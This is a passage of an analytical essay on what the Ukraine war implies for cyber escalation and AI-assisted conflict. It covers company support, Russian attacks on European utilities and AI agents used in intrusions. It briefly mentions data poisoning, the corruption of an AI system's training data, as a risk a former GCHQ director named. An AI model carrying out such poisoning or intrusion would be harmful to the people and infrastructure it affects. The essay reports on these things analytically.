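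Hannigan's point about Ukraine's citizens is better supported. Early in the invasion, a senior defence ministry official had a call circulated in the country's technology community for volunteers to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and help defend it. Respondents to CCDCOE's survey said that personal contacts often worked better than official channels in a crisis. However, such arrangements can collapse when someone changes jobs.

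### Why the companies helped

Much of the evidence for the companies' importance comes from the companies themselves. Lawfare, for example, argued that they had become "integral, necessary players", relying partly on Microsoft's reporting. Hannigan's job at BlueVoyant, a cybersecurity company, similarly gives him an interest in emphasizing the role of companies.

Nearly all the company representatives Schroeder interviewed said the clear moral case for Ukraine had influenced their decision to help. But the companies also benefited. Some had paid contracts. Others learned about Russian methods before their competitors did, and one security executive called this access "a gold mine". Another executive said governments were more likely to buy from a company after seeing its work in Ukraine. These benefits are a reason to discount general claims that the companies saved Ukraine, though they don't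 show that the help was ineffective.

Their motives also affect whether they would help again. Axon and colleagues worry that the "outrage factor" will fade as the war goes on and costs rise. They also think conditions were unusually favourable, because many companies already knew Ukraine well and Russia's limited use of advanced attacks early on gave the defenders time to prepare.

Many of the companies also had little business to lose by taking sides. Schroeder cites a 2024 study of 18 American technology companies that had helped on the battlefield or kept essential services running. None had significant economic ties to Russia. Many would find it much harder to help Taiwan against China, because they have factories, suppliers and customers in China. Hannigan acknowledged this problem in 2025, when The Cipher Brief asked him whether the companies' attitudes might change. He said "we're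 all concerned about polarization" and about companies "being torn between East and West".

### Dependence on foreign companies

More than 85 percent of the organisations in CCDCOE's survey relied heavily on foreign technology companies, mostly American. Several technical experts said changing supplier would mean rebuilding their systems from scratch. The government adopted rules in 2024 to stop state bodies from becoming tied to one supplier. Most respondents still thought the war justified relying on foreign companies. One official said the danger of losing data in the fighting "far outweighs the risk of storing data abroad".

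The best-known example of the danger is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine's army and government came to depend on it after the invasion. In October 2022 Musk said SpaceX would no longer provide the service for free, which Brooks describes as a threat to cut Ukraine off. Musk also refused to provide coverage for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet, which he said risked escalating the war. SpaceX separately restricted the use of Starlink near the front. In 2023 the American defence department took on a contract to pay for the service, but SpaceX kept control of it.

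Some officials in Washington thought Musk was entitled to protect his business, while others objected that he was making foreign policy. Hannigan had made a similar complaint in 2014, when technology companies were deciding which of GCHQ's requests concerned terrorism. He later told the Combating Terrorism Center that there was "something completely anti-democratic" about this, because governments at least are elected. The same objection applies to his coalition of defence if a company can leave it whenever it likes.

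An American government could also put pressure on the companies, most of which have their headquarters in the United States. Beecroft noted in 2022 that even European governments might be uncomfortable relying on decisions made in a few American boardrooms.

### Western support in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 European governments were organising more of the help. Estonia and Luxembourg lead the IT Coalition, a group of 18 countries that supplies Ukraine's armed forces with communications, computing and cyber security. The coalition had raised €1.1 billion by May 2025. The Tallinn Mechanism, which 11 countries set up for civilian cyber defence, had raised about $210 million by the end of 2024. The United States belongs to the Tallinn Mechanism but has remained an observer in the IT Coalition. In February 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called on European countries to provide the "overwhelming"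 share of Ukraine's defence funding.

CDAC's work had slowed by then, partly because many companies now dealt with Ukraine directly and partly because CDAC and its members were short of money. In March 2026 CCDCOE warned that several organisations relied on temporary grants and donated services for important defences, and might be unable to pay for them when the aid ended.

Ukraine has started to join the EU Cyber Reserve, through which companies agree in advance to help during a major attack. Joining would make emergency help less dependent on goodwill, but it would not give Ukraine an alternative to the American cloud services that most of its organisations use every day.

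## What the war implies for escalation and for AI-assisted conflict

Escalation can mean that a conflict spreads to more countries or becomes more severe. Hannigan's 2022 article was mostly about spread. Russia had not openly attacked the economies imposing sanctions on it, so some commentators were asking whether governments had needed to warn Western companies at all, as the American "Shields Up" campaign had done.

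### Hannigan's forecast for the West

Hannigan gave three reasons in The Cipher Brief why no such campaign had come. Russia had limited capacity and needed its skilled hackers for the invasion. A large attack could backfire by uniting Western governments just when Russia hoped they would tire of the war. Western defences had also improved, partly because the warnings gave careless companies a new reason to get basic security right.

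Hannigan warned that Russia's priorities might change if sanctions hurt more, if its army did very badly in eastern Ukraine or if the war froze. Russian hackers had a long record of hiding in Western supply chains and infrastructure, so he considered it prudent to assume that they had access they had not yet used. He thought Russia would probably use this access at some stage against particular targets or, if the war went badly, "lash out indiscriminately".

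### Attacks on European utilities

European governments have since blamed Russia, or groups they link to it, for several attacks on water, heat and power. One of the earliest was on a Danish waterworks in late 2024. According to Euronews (2025), a group called Z-Pentest altered the water pressure and burst at least three pipes in Køge, south of Copenhagen. About 50 households had no water for seven hours, and another 450 had none for an hour. A year later, Denmark's military intelligence agency assessed in *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025) that the group has links to the Russian state.

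On 7 April 2025 hackers took control of a dam at Bremanger in western Norway and opened a floodgate. ArcticToday reports that 500 litres of water a second poured out for four hours, about seven million litres in total, and that nobody was hurt. According to The Record, the dam serves a fishery and is not part of the power grid. Norway's security police suspect pro-Russian hackers. A few months later a group that the Swedish government said had links to Russian intelligence attacked a Swedish heating plant, without serious consequences (Blackburn, *Sweden foiled pro-Russian cyberattack on thermal power plant in 2025, minister says*, 2026).

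The most serious attack came in Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, described it in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. At the farms they damaged the controllers that let the grid operator run the sites remotely, in many cases by loading corrupted software that made the devices restart endlessly. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. At the heating plant the attackers had taken over administrators' accounts and tried to spread a wiper, malware that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

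A second, smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. Its staff first thought a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. They found a plant controller that still had its factory password, and from there they shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the equipment from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

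In July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for the attack on Poland. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the British government said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. CERT Polska's findings do not support that, because it calculated that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. The 500,000 figure matches the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, so the likely worst case was cold homes in midwinter, which would still have been dangerous.

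### How well the forecast held up

If the governments are right about who was responsible, Hannigan correctly predicted attacks on particular Western targets. The December attack in Poland fits his forecast best. CERT Polska matched the attackers' infrastructure to a group with a known interest in energy companies, and this was the first destructive attack publicly attributed to that group. Intruders had been inside the large heating plant since at least March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they also carried out the December attack.

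But none of this shows that Russia used access it had stockpiled by 2022. Much of the access in Poland was easy to get. The farms' remote login systems did not require a second proof of identity, and many devices had default passwords. When Britain and the EU named Centre 16, the United States and its allies also warned that the unit was scanning the internet for devices with default or weak passwords, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

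The indiscriminate attack has not come, although the war has arguably gone badly enough for Russia to meet Hannigan's condition. In May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said that Russian troops were "going backwards on the battlefield" and that almost half a million had died (Newsday, 2026). Russia may still fear uniting its opponents, and the Polish attack did unite them to some extent by helping to bring about the first joint package of British and EU cyber sanctions. However, a government very worried about a backlash would probably not have tried to disable a heating plant in a snowstorm.

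Small attacks may also serve Russia's purposes well enough. By December 2025, an Associated Press database held 147 incidents in a campaign of sabotage and disruption that Western officials attribute to Russia. According to SecurityWeek, officials told the AP that Russia wants to reduce support for Ukraine, find Europe's weak spots and tie up its police. Proxies can do much of this without taking Russia's best hackers away from Ukraine. Limited capacity therefore did less to stop attacks from spreading beyond Ukraine than Hannigan suggested, though it may better explain why the damage has stayed small.

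In Poland, the attackers used a wiper against the manufacturing company that spared domain controllers, as some of the wipers in Ukraine did. Russia had no prospect of governing Poland, which makes it more likely that the attackers in Ukraine were also protecting their own access.

### What Hannigan has said about AI

In 2021 Hannigan told a London cyber security event that he had seen "virtually no evidence" of criminals or terrorists using AI, with a couple of exceptions. He thought people were confusing AI with ordinary automation. Hellard, in *AI is too risky for hackers, says former GCHQ boss*, reports that he cited the SolarWinds hack as an example, a sophisticated operation that looked "hand-curated" to him. Using AI would have made it harder for the attackers to stay hidden. But he expected hackers to adopt AI soon.

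He was already more concerned about data poisoning, or corrupting the data an AI system learns from so that it gives wrong results. Driverless cars and automated medical diagnosis were becoming common, and he thought a system with bad data could do something "completely wrong" with serious consequences.

By 2023 Hannigan was most worried about false content. He told the University of Oxford that AI could undermine trust "on an industrial scale" because people would not know whether what they saw was real. He thought talk of "killer robots" distracted from this more urgent problem, and that politicians and regulators lacked the skills to understand what they were regulating.

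In autumn 2025 The Cipher Brief asked Hannigan how concerned he was about AI's effect on ransomware and supply chains. He talked mainly about how governments and businesses adopt AI. He said they were still dealing with the effects of 20 or 30 years of software that wasn't designed to be secure, and he wanted them to build AI systems securely from the start. He named data poisoning as a particular risk.

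In these statements, Hannigan does not explain how AI might make a conflict spread or become more severe. He was mostly talking about the security of AI systems and about disinformation, not about what AI would have changed in Ukraine. Any argument that AI removes the limits on Russian cyber attacks is an inference from his account of the war, not his own view.

### More attacks with the same number of hackers

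AI weakens the lesson about limited capacity more than any other lesson from Ukraine. Ilves and Rogers (2026), in *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks*, write that hackers associated with Russia's FSB or General Staff now use AI agents to break into Ukrainian networks. The agents then move from machine to machine by themselves and report to human operators, who decide whether to steal data, plant malware or shut down the service. Ilves and Rogers attribute to AI a 2,500 percent rise in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous year.

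Hannigan's 2021 remark about the lack of evidence is therefore out of date, as he expected it would be. But the damage does not rise in proportion to the 26-fold increase in low-severity attacks. The targets include notaries and medical institutions as well as the police. Some attacks are more worrying than the "low-severity" label suggests, because they jam soldiers' mobile devices or send out fake air-raid alerts.

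One wiper used in the Polish attack appears to be an early example of malware that AI helped to write. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably produced the part that overwrites files. It overwrites about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but the code is so inefficient that overwriting everything would have been quicker. The files still can't be recovered. The inefficiency is weak evidence that AI-written malware will stay clumsy, because models have improved a great deal since December 2025.

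After the first weeks of the invasion, Russia seems to have run short of unused malware and access to Ukrainian networks. If AI can write new malware with little effort and help find new ways in, Russia could keep up an intense campaign for much longer. This may be the most important difference between a war that began now and the one that began in 2022, but it is an inference, and nobody has yet seen such a campaign.

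AI should also shorten preparation, but it probably won't eliminate it. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that the attackers spent 11 days exploring the smaller Polish heating plant's network. They scanned for equipment, tried passwords and connected to the controllers on Christmas Day. An AI agent could do much of this faster. On the day of the attack, the attackers disabled some of the equipment with scripts, a form of ordinary automation that Hannigan distinguished from AI.

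Even so, the attackers failed to reach some of the plant's motor controls because they tried the wrong port, and CERT Polska thinks they had not explored the network thoroughly enough. Sabotaging a plant takes knowledge of its equipment. An attacker who uses AI to work faster may make more such mistakes, unless the AI is also good at learning how the plant works.

### The race to fix flaws

Ukraine's defenders use AI too. Ilves and Rogers describe paid bug hunters who use it to scan government networks, and AI tools that sort real threats from false alarms. AI also eases the defenders' shortage of people, because small, specialised models let a few engineers protect large military units.

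Fixing flaws quickly has become more urgent. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in April 2026 that the time organisations have to apply critical fixes is "coming down to minutes" from days (Manthorpe, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, 2026). In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. Their joint statement (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026) tells organisations to assume breaches will occur and to practise containing and recovering from them.

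Suppose researchers use an AI model to examine software behind a large share of the world's websites, find a serious flaw and report it privately to the developers, who release a fix. The fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI can speed up the comparison. Website owners are then in a race to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

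If word of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready, owners might have to limit access to their own sites until they could install it, so even a successful defence could disrupt those sites.

The defenders in this example have a chance because researchers on their side found the flaw first. If a hostile state found it first and kept quiet, website owners would have no warning. The risk of a leak also makes intelligence harder to share. A warning has to reach enough people to protect them, but each extra recipient makes it more likely that attackers will hear of the flaw before a fix is ready.

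Sharing information about attacks still helps in ways that AI does not undermine. For example, CERT Polska investigated the smaller heating plant only because it knew about the other attacks that day. But the technical traces of known malware may become less useful if attackers can have a model write different code for each victim. This prediction is an inference, though CERT Polska already found the AI-written wiper too generic to help identify the attackers.

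### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, gives three reasons why cyber attacks have caused so much harm but no catastrophe. People rarely leave human safety entirely to computers, so trains stop when their signals fail. Only a few states can carry out the most damaging attacks, and those states think carefully before they do. And the tools that help attackers also help defenders. In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, Martin thinks it is too early to tell whether this balance will last.

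The second reason worries him most. AI makes attacks cheaper and easier, and terrorist groups that acquired serious capabilities might not be as cautious as Russia or China. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the most advanced AI-assisted attacks will probably remain with capable states, which have the money, data and expertise to adapt models for them (*Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). Both could be right, since weaker groups can become more dangerous without catching up with those states.

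Horne was calmer in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, and had shared it only with selected organisations. He called such models "warning shots" but did not consider AI a national security threat at that point. He said they were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities. If so, organisations already know to install updates and replace equipment that is too old to fix.

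Horne's point is a good answer to fears of an unknown superweapon, but it is less reassuring about Russia. In 2022 Russia's hackers ran short of people, access and unused malware rather than ideas, and AI that merely helps them do the same things faster and more often would ease those shortages.

Other officials are more worried. The Five Eyes agencies, with Horne among the signatories, wrote that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Keast-Butler said the West risks losing the contest in cyberspace unless it treats security much more urgently. On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, predicted "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption", as CBS News reported in *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Intelligence chiefs have an interest in getting attention and money for their agencies, but they also see evidence that outsiders do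 not.

Britain's planned response lags behind the threat these officials describe. GCHQ wants to build a national defence in which AI agents detect and answer attacks faster than people can. The plan was still a blueprint in May 2026, according to The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'*, and Newsday reported that the system was several years from completion.

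AI probably helps defenders most where one organisation can find a flaw and quickly update many computers, as large cloud companies can. It helps attackers most against places like the Polish wind farms, which have old devices, factory passwords and few staff. An AI tool can easily find a factory password, but someone at the wind farm still has to change it. Hakmeh (2026) notes in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever* that most attacks still exploit old, familiar weaknesses.

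### Blaming the wrong country

AI could also contribute to escalation without making any single attack more destructive. If AI-written code carries fewer signs of its origin, governments may take longer to identify an attacker or blame the wrong one. False content of the kind Hannigan described in 2023 could add to the confusion. He has not made this argument, but recent cases show how easily people can be mistaken even without much help from AI.

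In autumn 2026 attackers tampered with refrigeration units in European supermarkets and spoiled millions of euros' worth of frozen food. Many people suspected Russia, but the Kremlin denied involvement on 5 November (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Denies It’s Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets*, 2026). France blamed Iran for the attacks on 700 of its supermarkets, according to YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026). After the attack on Poland, security companies first blamed Russian military intelligence, and governments took more than six months to formally name the FSB.

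Such delays matter little when the response is sanctions, but they would matter much more if a government thought a cyber attack was the start of an invasion, as the attacks of February 2022 were. Keast-Butler said in May that "the risk of miscalculation is as high as I've ever seen it", though she was speaking about Russia and national security generally, not only about AI. In the Russian operations that Ilves and Rogers describe, AI agents break in, but people still decide whether to shut down a service. As long as that remains true, AI can speed up an attack and confuse the victim, but a human attacker still chooses how much damage to do.
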